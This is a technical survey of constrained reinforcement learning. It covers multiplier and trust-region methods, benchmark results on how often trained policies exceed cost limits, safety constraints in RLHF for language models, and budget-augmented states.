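A grid world with two bridges illustrates the effect of imperfect training. The agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact solver found the best policy for each penalty weight, the duality gap fell to almost zero. Taking a single gradient step per weight reduced the gap more slowly, and for this method the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge with both methods.

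This result can fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may take any value between two limits and the policy must meet its constraint in the worst case. The duality gap is positive unless the two limits are equal. The worst case can differ between policies, so the average cost is no longer a fixed weighted sum of visits and the mixing argument fails.

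Rewarding the policy for randomness can remove the cycling. Suppose the agent receives a bonus for randomness with weight 0.1, as in the earlier soft actor-critic example. The probability of incurring a cost of 1 in a quiet step is then almost exactly 1/(1 + e^((λ−1)/0.1)), which is 73% at λ = 0.9, 50% at λ = 1 and 27% at λ = 1.1. The average cost now changes smoothly with λ, and with η = 0.03 the updates settle at λ = 1 and an average cost of 14.

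### Adjusting the price during training

Training a policy to completion for every value of the multiplier λ takes a lot of computation, so most algorithms update the policy and the multiplier together. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced an algorithm of the same name, RCPO, which makes three kinds of update at different speeds. As the agent acts, the algorithm records the reward r and cost c of each step and computes the penalised reward, r − λc. A second network, the critic, updates fastest and learns to predict the discounted total of the penalised reward. The policy updates more slowly, towards actions with higher predicted totals. The multiplier updates slowest, rising when the measured cost is above the threshold and falling when it is below, so that the policy trains with an almost constant multiplier.

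RCPO's critic learns from one step to the next, so it can't use a constraint that doesn't break down by step, such as a limit on a robot's average torque over an episode. RCPO therefore trains the critic on a discounted sum of costs to guide the policy, but updates the multiplier using the actual constraint, estimated from sampled episodes.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. This assumption is plausible for a robot that can always apply no torque. The theorem does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one within the limit, and it describes what happens as training continues indefinitely. In their tests with a 25% limit on average torque, three of six simulated robots finished slightly above the limit, the highest at 26.7%.

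The multiplier λ in RCPO adds up past errors, so it reacts slowly. If the cost stays above the budget for a long time, λ keeps growing, and it starts to fall only after the cost is back below the budget. By then λ may be far too high, so the cost drops well under the budget before rising again. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the instability to the ideal λ for a given policy, which is infinite if the policy is over the budget and zero if it is under. The step size for λ therefore matters a great deal.

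Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy in 2020 that treats the multiplier as the output of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering for holding a quantity such as temperature at a target. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the current excess over the budget, the price is

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (latest change in cost))

where the three K values are constants that the designer chooses. The ordinary update corresponds to the integral term alone. The proportional term responds to an excess at once and disappears with it. The derivative term responds to the trend. If the average cost in three successive batches is 10, 12 and 13.5 and the budget is 14, the integral term is still lowering the price, but the derivative term pushes it up before any breach of the budget.

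PID control reduces oscillation during training but adds no guarantee about the final policy. Sun and colleagues say it addresses oscillation and overshoot, but that methods in this family still have difficulty when the policy is a neural network. Liu and colleagues write that methods alternating between policy and multiplier updates offer little guarantee of safety, either during training or after convergence.

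Their alternative calculates the penalty weight λ instead of adjusting it by trial and error. For the states in a batch of past experience, it computes new action probabilities proportional to the old probability times exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η). Q_r and Q_c are the expected future reward and cost of the action, and η controls how far the new probabilities can move from the old ones. The values of λ and η come from a convex problem that usually has a single solution. Supervised learning then fits the network to the new probabilities. The exponential has the same smoothing effect as the randomness bonus described above. The resulting policy is still only as accurate as the estimates of Q_r and Q_c and the network's fit.

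### Limiting the overshoot of each update

A robot that learns in a factory can do damage before training ends. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget.

Each update begins with a batch of episodes from the current policy. The algorithm uses them to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much the action would raise or lower the expected total compared with the policy's usual behaviour. It estimates this separately for reward and cost, then uses the estimates to predict both totals for nearby policies. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget and whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, measures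 this difference. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

The prediction can be wrong because it uses the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy may visit others. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the error:

C(new policy) ≤ B + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)²

In this formula, ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The bound applies to each update separately, so overshoots don't accumulate. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the overshoot is at most 1.3. This is informative if each step's cost is between 0 and 1, because the discounted total then can't exceed 10. With γ = 0.99 and the other values unchanged, the bound is 140, although the total can't exceed 100. For long tasks, the bound may therefore guarantee nothing, even if the method works well in practice.

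The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. For neural networks, CPO replaces the conditions with simpler approximations, and Liu and colleagues say these usually lead to high costs. Sometimes no policy in the trust region has a low enough predicted cost. Sun and colleagues note that methods of this type then need an improvised rule for getting back within the budget. Achiam and colleagues describe an alternative that would keep every policy within the budget if the first one was, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

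A recent method replaces the worst-case bound with one that more data can tighten. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that CPO and multiplier methods generally do not guarantee that a policy meets its constraint throughout training. At each update, their method looks for the change in the network's weights that is closest to the one that would most improve reward, subject to

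αV + g·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

V is the current excess over the limit, ξ is the change in the weights, g is the gradient of the excess, and α and β are positive constants. When a policy is well below the limit, V is negative, which leaves room for a change that raises cost. At the limit, V is zero and the change must not raise cost. Above the limit, the change must reduce cost by an amount that grows with the excess.

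If the first policy was safe, the excess over the limit then stays below a small level throughout training, with high probability. If it wasn't, the excess shrinks towards that level, also with high probability. The level depends on the bias in the estimates and on a sampling error that falls with more episodes per update. A designer who wants no excess can lower the limit by the same amount.

The number of episodes the theorem requires is very large because it grows with the number of weights. For a network with 10,000 weights, gradient estimates bounded by 1 and a sampling error of 0.1, the formula gives about 44 million episodes per update for 99% confidence over 1,000 updates. Mestres and colleagues used far more practical settings to train policies that ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they say these experiments did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. Their framework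 also accepts a limit on the probability of a collision without converting it into an average cost.

### Writing a per-action limit as a CMDP

None of these methods removes the 5-unit purchases from the spending problem if the only constraint is a budget of 14. To enforce the per-action limit in a CMDP, the designer can add Sun and colleagues' breach count as a second cost with its own budget, d. As with visits to unsafe states, capping the expected count at d also caps the probability of any breach at d.

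Under this constraint alone, the agent in the spending problem can earn 10 + 7d. It earns 10 by spending 1 every time, and each breach in a busy step adds 7. With d = 0.05, it earns 10.35 by breaching in 2.5% of busy steps, and 4.9% of episodes contain a breach. If a breach ends the episode, as a crash does for the simulated Mars rover in the RCPO experiments, an episode can contain at most one breach, so the average number of breaches per episode equals the probability that an episode contains one.

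Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove corresponding results for an agent that must stay in a safe set of states. If the agent's probability of being outside that set averages at most 0.5% per step over a ten-step episode, it has at least a 95% chance of staying inside the set throughout.

Discounting weakens the guarantee over time. A breach at step t adds only γ^t to a discounted count, so the budget must be at most γ^T × δ to keep the probability of a breach by step T at or below δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the budget is 0.018 for T = 100 and about 0.000002 for T = 1,000. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) end the episode at a violation and interpret the threshold as a failure probability discounted over time. Under this interpretation, with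 γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts for only 0.13.

In theory, a CMDP with d set to zero is as strict as a per-action limit. But no policy can have fewer than zero breaches, so none is strictly below the budget. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the bound on the multiplier no longer applies. In the spending problem, breaches can add at most 14 to the reward, so the optimal multiplier is at most 14/d when d is positive. This bound matches the general rule for fines in the previous section, and it goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

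This problem still has a finite multiplier, and any value of 7 or more works. Linear programs with a solution always have one, but the theorem on zero duality gap does not guarantee one for general problems with infinitely many states.

A budget of zero also causes a problem during training. The measured excess is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Because a softmax policy always has some chance of a breach, the multiplier keeps growing throughout training, and eventually the penalties become so large that the agent has difficulty learning. Setting the budget d to a small positive value avoids this, but permits a small chance of a breach.

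### Shortening the horizon after each breach

Some limits apply at every moment and aren't part of a larger budget. A walking robot that puts too much torque on a joint in one step can't make up for it by using less in the next. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) presents a constraint designed for such limits. The method treats each violation as a chance that the episode stops counting, instead of adding violations up.

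If an action violates a limit by c, the method assigns it a continuation probability of e^(−kc), where k sets the severity, so an action with no violation has a probability of 1. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and the weight of all future rewards by this probability. In one of its two versions, the simulation continues after a violation, and only the credit for later rewards shrinks. The formal constraint sets a minimum probability of "surviving" until a random stopping time, whose distribution depends on the discount factor.

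In this design, the multiplier only adds a constant to the reward for each step the agent survives. One multiplier is enough for any number of limits, because they all affect the same continuation probability. When the reward is 1 minus the effort used, the 1 already rewards survival, and training may not need multiplier updates at all. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles in this way, with limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. Its best match to human walking was 62.9%, close to the 64.6% reached with an existing method, and it took 21 million simulation steps instead of 90 million.

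The agent can still breach the limit whenever the reward outweighs the loss. Suppose each 5-unit purchase in the spending problem has a continuation probability of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the agent sees how many steps remain. If V is the reward it can expect later, a breach in a busy step is worth 0.37 × (8 + V), and spending 1 unit is worth 1 + V. The breach is worth more when V is below 3.07, which is true in the last three steps. The agent therefore stays within the limit for the first seven steps and breaches it in any busy step after that, so 49% of episodes contain a breach. Preventing this would require a continuation probability below 1/8, because there is no future reward to lose at the final step.

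The survival score also does not determine the average cost. With k = 1, the score depends on the average of e^(−G), where G is the total violation up to the stopping time. If G is 10 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, the score is 0.90 and the average total violation is 1. Raising the 10 to 1,000 leaves the score at 0.90 but raises the average to 100. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a fixed score can coexist with an arbitrarily large average cost, and identify a special pattern of violations for which one determines the other. They state that the method discourages unsafe actions without prohibiting them. Where an action must never occur, they recommend combining the method with a mechanism that can block or correct the action, or using such a mechanism instead.

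## How often do trained policies break constraints in experiments?

Most experiments report the average cost per episode, because that is what a CMDP limits. On the standard benchmark of simulated robots, policies trained with established methods often have an average cost close to the limit, and sometimes far above it. Few papers also report the share of episodes that exceeded the limit, which can be large even when the average is low.

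### Ways to count a breach

In the spending problem, one of the earlier policies spends 1 unit in each quiet step and 5 in each busy one. With a budget of 20 and a per-action limit of 2, researchers could describe its breaches in several ways:

| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Average cost of an episode | 18 |
| Average cost of the most expensive half of episodes | 21.9 |
| Average cost of the most expensive tenth | 27.6 |
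| Share of episodes over the budget | 32% |
| Share of episodes with an action over the per-action limit | 89% |

The policy meets its budget by the first measure. The next two measures are examples of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses a measure like the last one, counting how many of 100 test episodes incur a constraint penalty at any point.

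Tests with few episodes can also miss violations. If 5% of a policy's episodes exceed the limit, a ten-episode test has a 60% chance of including none of them. Two of the studies below used ten episodes per policy in some or all of their tests.

These measures describe a finished policy. To measure breaches during training, researchers often use the cost rate, which is the total constraint cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps.

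### Simulated robots

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early set of tasks for this research. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration and ran several algorithms on the tasks as baselines. They focused mainly on breaches during training because they expected more agents to learn in the real world instead of in simulation.

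*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark with more robots, tasks and algorithms. In its navigation tasks, a robot incurs costs for touching or displacing hazards or for leaving a safe region (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). In its running and walking tasks, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise (*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, 2025).

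The cost of a running episode is therefore the number of steps the robot spends above the speed limit. Milosevic and colleagues give the benchmark's usual limit on this cost as an expected total of 25. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so a robot can speed on an average of 2.5% of the steps in a full-length episode and still pass. This constraint uses the breach count from the previous section, with a budget of 25 instead of zero.

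In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) tested nine methods on eight of these tasks. They trained their own methods and five established ones with five random seeds each, then ran every trained policy for 100 episodes, giving 500 episodes per method on each task. The established methods were CVPO, which calculates the multiplier directly, and combinations of a standard algorithm, SAC (soft actor-critic) or TD3, with an ordinary or PID-controlled multiplier. The new method, SGPC, pulls the policy towards nearby actions with lower predicted cost whenever the policy's predicted cost is above the limit. A separate comparison added CPO and a related method, CUP.

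| Method | Tasks with average cost over 25 | Highest average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, ordinary multiplier | 4 of 8 | 195.3 |
| TD3, ordinary multiplier | 3 of 8 | 72.9 |
| SAC, PID multiplier | 3 of 8 | 34.1 |
| TD3, PID multiplier | 2 of 8 | 32.4 |
| CVPO | 1 of 8 | 25.1 |
| CPO | 6 of 8 | 61.1 |
| CUP | 2 of 8 | 119.4 |
| SAC with SGPC | 0 of 8 | 14.4 |
| TD3 with SGPC | 0 of 8 | 15.6 |

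The first five methods exceeded the limit in 13 of 40 cases. In nine of those cases the excess was less than 4 units, and five training runs are too few to reliably distinguish excesses that small from chance. PID control made the worst overshoots much smaller, as it was designed to do. CPO and CUP may have needed more training, since they learn only from fresh episodes and their results were still improving on several tasks. The SGPC results come from the method's own developers.

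Lower limits were harder to meet. On four of the tasks, Liu, Zhang and Cong also trained with limits of 15 and 5. The five established methods exceeded a limit of 25 in 6 of 20 cases, a limit of 15 in 11 and a limit of 5 in 13. Lowering the limit did not always lower the cost. On a one-legged hopping robot, TD3 with an ordinary multiplier had an average cost of 73 with a limit of 25, 7 with a limit of 15 and 390 with a limit of 5.

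Results for the same algorithm also vary widely between studies. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25, three seeds and ten test episodes per policy. The average cost was over the limit in 12 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. SAC with an ordinary multiplier averaged 57 on a task of steering a small robot to a goal, compared with 21 in the SGPC experiments, and 265 on the hopping robot, compared with 17. Eckel and colleagues trained for 10 million steps instead of 3 million and 1 million, and the algorithm's settings also differed.

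### What an average can hide

The average cost of 195.3 in the table above is for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and has a standard deviation of 389.3. HalfCheetah episodes always run to the time limit, so costs range from 0 to 1,000, and the largest possible standard deviation for an average of 195.3 is about 396. The reported value is so close to this maximum that at least 94% of episodes must have had costs below 100 or above 900. Most likely, one of the five training runs produced a policy that exceeded the speed limit almost constantly, while the other four stayed within the limit or close to it. The method also had the highest average reward on this task, which makes sense if one policy ignored the speed limit.

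An average just under the limit can be equally hard to interpret. CVPO's average cost on the goal-reaching task was 24.9, with a standard deviation of 25.3. Costs of about 51 in 49% of episodes and 0 in the rest would produce those numbers, but so would costs of about 22 in 99% of episodes and 277 in the other 1%. The share of episodes over the limit could therefore be 49% or 1%, and Liu, Zhang and Cong do not report it.

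A very low average is more informative because, by Markov's inequality, the share of episodes with a cost of 25 or more is at most the average divided by 25. SAC with SGPC averaged 12.6 on the goal-reaching task, so the bound is about 50%. On a two-legged walker it averaged 1.5, which lowers the bound to 6%. On HalfCheetah its average rounded to 0.0, which means there were fewer than 25 speeding steps across all 500 episodes.

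Eckel and colleagues report the average cost for all episodes and for the half with the highest costs. On a small two-dimensional task with a limit of 5, CPO averaged 4.94 overall but 6.35 in the high-cost half. On the goal-reaching task, CPO averaged 42.6 overall and 85.2 in the high-cost half. The second number is exactly double the first, so the other half must have had zero cost.

An episode can have a low cost because it was short. In the hopping robot task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that falls early has less time to exceed the speed limit. Early in training, one algorithm had lower costs per episode than another on this task, but its episodes were much shorter and it spent a larger fraction of them in continuous violation of the limit.

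*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) plots the cumulative cost within each of 40 episodes for one trained policy per task. The policies it selected for running and walking had costs near zero throughout. In the navigation episodes with the highest costs, violations built up over much of the episode instead of coming from one accident. For some older training runs, the paper reports only average costs because the logs from OmniSafe, a widely used library of constrained training algorithms, did not include each episode's cost.

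### Breaches before training ends

A policy with no breaches at the end of training may have committed many on the way. Eckel and colleagues show this with a task in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden zone around it. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the limit on their average cost is 5. On the hardest version of the task, three algorithms had the same cost rate in training but very different final policies:

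| Algorithm | Cost per step in training | Average episode cost after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| SAC with a CVaR constraint | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAC with a barrier penalty | 0.11 | 0 |

At a rate of 0.11 per step, the million steps of training add up to about 110,000 units of cost. A robot trained outside a simulator would have committed all of these breaches before learning a policy with no breaches.

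The cost rate can be the same for a hundred brief violations and one long one, so Eckel and colleagues also measure persistence. For each batch of training episodes, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a fraction of the episode's length. They then average the highest of these values within each third of training. In the last third on the same task, the result was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for SAC with a CVaR constraint. CPO's final policy was much worse, but its longest violations in training were shorter. Shorter violations may make training safer in applications where damage builds up over time, but may not help where it occurs at first contact.

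### Scheduling, inventory and power

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests constrained training on nine industrial planning problems, such as ordering stock, scheduling maintenance and running generators. For the deterministic cases tested, an optimisation solver can find the best plan that meets every constraint, which gives a reference for reward and cost. The table shows six of the problems and two of the five algorithms: TRPO-Lag, which uses a multiplier, and P3O, which uses a penalty. Costs are averages over ten test episodes, and their units differ between problems.

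| Problem | Solver's reward (cost 0) | TRPO-Lag: reward, cost | P3O: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,198, 0 | 1,499, 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273, 19.9 | −1,188, 752 |
| Generator scheduling | −197,258 | −218,334, 9.2 | −556,101, 0 |
| Grid batteries | −54,173 | −90,266, 0.02 | −111,255, 0.02 |
| Blending | 1,800 | 0.03, 190 | 0.04, 270 |
| Batch production | 364 | −12, 71 | −32, 71 |

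In compressor maintenance, P3O earned a higher reward than the solver. No plan that meets the constraints can do this, so P3O must have broken them. DDPG-Lag was a more extreme case in a power-grid expansion problem. It earned −19, while the best permitted plan earned −268, and it incurred a constraint cost of 689,140.

Of the 40 combinations of five algorithms and eight problems, nine had no constraint violations, five of them on the inventory problem. P3O avoided all violations in generator scheduling, but its operating costs were 2.8 times the solver's. On blending and batch production, every algorithm broke constraints and still earned far less than the solver.

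Averages represent individual test episodes better here than in the robot tasks, because the problems are deterministic and results varied little between episodes. Costs are also defined differently. In the battery problem, the simulator lowers any charging rate that exceeds the limit and records the excess as a cost, so the simulated battery never charges faster than permitted. The cost therefore measures how far the policy's requested rate exceeded the limit, and a real installation would need its own mechanism to enforce that limit.

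The experiments also show a gap between training and test costs. On the inventory problem, P3O's test cost was zero, but Ramanujam and colleagues flag it as significantly different from the training cost. They define a significant difference as more than 100, so the final training episodes must have averaged a cost above 100.

### Language models under an average limit on harm

In the robot tasks, an episode's cost can't go below zero, which restricts how much it can offset a high-cost episode. In Safe RLHF, which limits a language model's average harm score, costs can be negative.

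The costs come from a second language model trained on human judgements. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, choose the more harmful one, and label each response safe or unsafe. The cost model learns a score C for each response such that the probability that response 1 is more harmful than response 2 is

1/(1 + e^(−(C₁ − C₂)))

It treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response with zero cost. A response with a cost of C = 2 therefore has an 88% probability of being unsafe, and one with C = −3 has about a 5% probability. The limit on average C is zero.

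This scale gives a lot of credit for tiny improvements in safety. Lowering C from −5 to −10 reduces the probability of harm from 0.7% to 0.005%. That hardly matters in practice, but it doubles the amount of harm the response can offset. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues give the example of one response at −10 and another at 5. The second is almost certainly unsafe, but the first more than offsets it, which makes this an extreme case of safety compensation.

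Their alternative, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0). It splits each training batch in two, training only for helpfulness on safe responses and for helpfulness minus λ times the cost on unsafe ones. λ can rise but never fall, as with a breach count whose budget is zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 in one experiment and 80 in another. Their theorem covers the uncapped problem, so it does not guarantee that the trained models produce no unsafe responses.

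They compared the methods while training Alpaca-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. They chose three sets of prompts, on which the model's initial average cost was above, near and below zero, and ran each method five times on each set with 128 responses per batch. On the set with average cost below zero, the model already met the average constraint even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, so Safe RLHF put little pressure on it to become safer. The earlier figure for Safe RLHF, about a third of responses still unsafe (around 43 of 128), comes from these runs, but the paper does not specify which set it describes. The same cost model guided the training and judged whether responses were safe.

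For the final test, they used a second judge, GPT-4o, which rated responses from 0 to 10 and counted those above 5 as safe.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe according to the cost model | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
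| Llama 3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost far below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model classified 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO reduced the share of unsafe responses with both starting models and both judges, and scored higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

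GPT-4o rated responses to different prompts, mostly from tests with malicious, hateful or physically dangerous requests, so the two columns of unsafe shares do not directly compare the judges. The Alpaca result for Safe RLHF (9.4%) comes from a model that Dai and colleagues had released, while the figure of one third comes from the RePO team's own training runs. This difference may partly explain why the Alpaca result is so much lower.

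### What other methods bound

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF's average constraint. It sets aside some prompts, trains on the rest with a stricter constraint, and then measures the cost of the trained model's responses to the prompts it set aside. From m responses with average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, it calculates an upper bound on the true average:

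C̄ + t × s/√m

For 95% confidence and a large m, t is about 1.65. If the bound is at or below zero, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the original model. The probability of returning a model whose average cost is too high is therefore at most about 5%.

Suppose 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound on the average is −0.48, so the model passes. With only 200 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be 0.17 and the model would fail. But if the costs follow a normal distribution, 46% of the responses are unsafe in both cases. The test protects against an unlucky sample of prompts but doesn't prevent safety compensation.

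The same kind of test can bound the share of unsafe responses if each unsafe response counts as 1 and each safe one as 0. With 30 unsafe responses out of 1,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.9%. The test would then compare this bound with the largest share the developer will accept.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies a fixed penalty weight to any excess in the average cost. Its theorem states that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of R/ε keeps the excess at or below ε. That weight is sufficient if rewards are never negative, but the usual argument requires 2R/ε if they span the whole range. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, these weights are 1,000 and 2,000. In practice, the method uses a moderate fixed weight without calculating R, so the theorem's guarantee may not apply to its experiments.

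Its cost model outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of an unbounded score, which limits how much low scores can offset high ones. For example, if the average is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of responses can score 0.5 or higher. The pair of responses at −10 and 5 would score about 0 and 0.99 on this scale. Their average would be about 0.5, which would fail any strict threshold.

### When the cost model is wrong

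All these limits apply to a learned model's score, which can be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives two examples from Safe RLHF's cost model. One response told a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick was unrealistic and suggested calling a locksmith. Another refused to help someone obtain information from government databases because "social engineering is dangerous and unethical". Humans labeled both responses safe, but the cost model scored them as unsafe. The paper attributes such errors partly to the model's sensitivity to words like "dangerous", and warns that the model can also miss harmful responses that avoid these words.

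It also cites the way the cost model learns from comparisons as a cause. When annotators compare two safe responses, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training raises that response's score. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, which do not determine the score that separates safe responses from unsafe ones. For example, adding 3 to every score would leave the differences between scores, and therefore all the predicted comparisons, unchanged. A developer has to calibrate the threshold in some other way before a bound on the average score has a clear meaning.

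Cost models make enough errors to affect the results above. Peng and colleagues trained a smaller cost model on the same human data, and it agreed with the safety labels on 86% of test responses. If a judge is wrong about 14% of responses, a measured unsafe share of 4% could be far from the true one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports about 92% agreement with human judgements for its own cost model, which still leaves errors on about 8% of responses. People who compared the paper's trained models with existing ones preferred the paper's models about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This comparison does not depend on a cost model, but it measures people's preferences rather than how often responses are unsafe.

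## What changes when the policy can see how much of the budget is left?

Most of the constrained methods so far train a policy whose input does not include how much of the budget it has used. A simulated runner that has used 24 of its 25 permitted speeding steps gets the same input as one in the same position that has used none, so it acts the same way. Researchers can change this by adding the remaining budget to the state, which they call state augmentation. The policy can then conserve or use the budget according to how much is left, although this input alone does not prevent it from exceeding the budget.

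### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Let b be the remaining budget. After every step,

b ← b − cost

The policy now chooses its action based on both the state s and the remaining budget b. The next b depends only on the current b and the cost of the action, so the enlarged problem is still Markov and ordinary training algorithms work on it.

In the spending problem, suppose that only the total budget of 20 applies. The agent is in a quiet step, has 5 units left, and has one more step to come. If it spends 1 unit now, it earns 1 and has 4 units left. That is too little for a 5-unit purchase, so the last step earns 1 whether it is busy or quiet, and the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If the agent holds back, it can spend 5 in the last step if that step is busy, for an expected reward of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4. Holding back is better, but with one unit more or less it would not be:

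| Units left | Expected reward if it spends 1 now | Expected reward if it holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With 4 units left, the agent already can't afford the large purchase, and with 6 it can afford both. A policy that sees only that the current step is quiet and that one more step remains has to treat the three cases alike, so it can't make the right choice in all of them.

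Repeating this calculation backwards from the last step to the first gives the best policy for the whole episode:

| What the policy sees | Requirement | Best average reward | Episodes over 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step number, busy or quiet | Never exceed 20 | 12.8 | 0% |
| Step number, busy or quiet, b | Never exceed 20 | 21.8 | 0% |
| Step number, busy or quiet | Average at most 20 | 24 | 32% |

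A policy that cannot see b has to keep its worst-case spending within the budget. Its best option is to allow the 5-unit purchase in each of two steps chosen in advance and spend 1 in each of the other eight, for a worst case of 18. Allowing the purchase in a third step would mean spending nothing in two others, and the average reward would fall to 12.2. A policy that sees b does not have to plan for the worst case, because it can cut back if many steps turn out to be busy. It earns only 2.2 units less than the 24 units of reward available under the average budget.

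A policy with a memory of its past costs could compute the remaining budget b. If b is added to the input, the network doesn't have to learn the sum.

### A budget in the state that still limits only the average

The number in the state can be a budget that an operator chooses after training, rather than a running balance. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) trains policies for budgeted Markov decision processes, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016 for problems with finitely many states. An ordinary CMDP fixes the budget before training, but a budgeted one takes the budget β as an input, and one policy should solve the CMDP for every β in a range.

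At each step, the policy picks an action and the budget for the next step. The algorithm requires only that the expected future cost, averaged over the policy's random choices, is at most β. It does not subtract the cost the agent has just incurred from the budget.

In a busy last step with β = 1, the spending agent would earn 1 by spending 1 unit. The best budgeted policy instead spends 5 units, five times its budget, with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Its average spending is also 1, but it earns 1.6 on average. With two steps left and β = 2, the agent could make the same gamble now and set the next budget to 1, for an average total spending of 2. If the gamble led to a 5-unit purchase, the next budget would still be 1, whereas a running balance would be −3.

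With the problem in this form, an algorithm can compute the best policy from estimates of future reward and cost. For each combination of action and next budget, it plots estimated reward against estimated cost. It then finds the upper edge of the smallest convex shape around the points and mixes the two neighbouring points on that edge whose costs lie on either side of β.

Carrara and colleagues prove that the correct estimates are a fixed point of their update rule, meaning the rule leaves them unchanged. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the corresponding rule brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeating it always leads to the same answer. They prove that their own rule lacks this property. Training is therefore not guaranteed to converge, or to reach the right estimates if it does, although it did converge in their experiments.

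One of those experiments simulated a two-lane road, where overtaking slow vehicles meant driving in the oncoming lane. The cost was the proportion of time spent in that lane. With a budget of 0, the trained policy still had an average cost of about 0.1. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to underestimates of future cost, which could come from the limited sample of experience or from the neural network. In a simulated phone dialogue, where the cost came from callers hanging up, the policy kept to all the budgets they tested. Its reward was almost as good as that of a baseline with a fixed penalty weight, which needed ten separate training runs to cover the range of budgets.

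Training data also mattered. In a maze with a risky, high-reward corridor and a safe, low-reward one, an agent that explored only for reward collected almost no experience of the safe corridor and did badly on low budgets. Starting each training episode with a random budget fixed this.

### Sauté RL: aiming never to exceed the budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), short for "safety augmented", uses the remaining budget to pursue the stricter goal of staying within the total with probability one. It leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and puts a wrapper around the simulator. The wrapper tracks the remaining budget, adds it to the observation, and replaces the reward with a large negative number, −n, once the budget has run out.

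If the limit applies to discounted costs, the update is

z ← (z − cost)/γ

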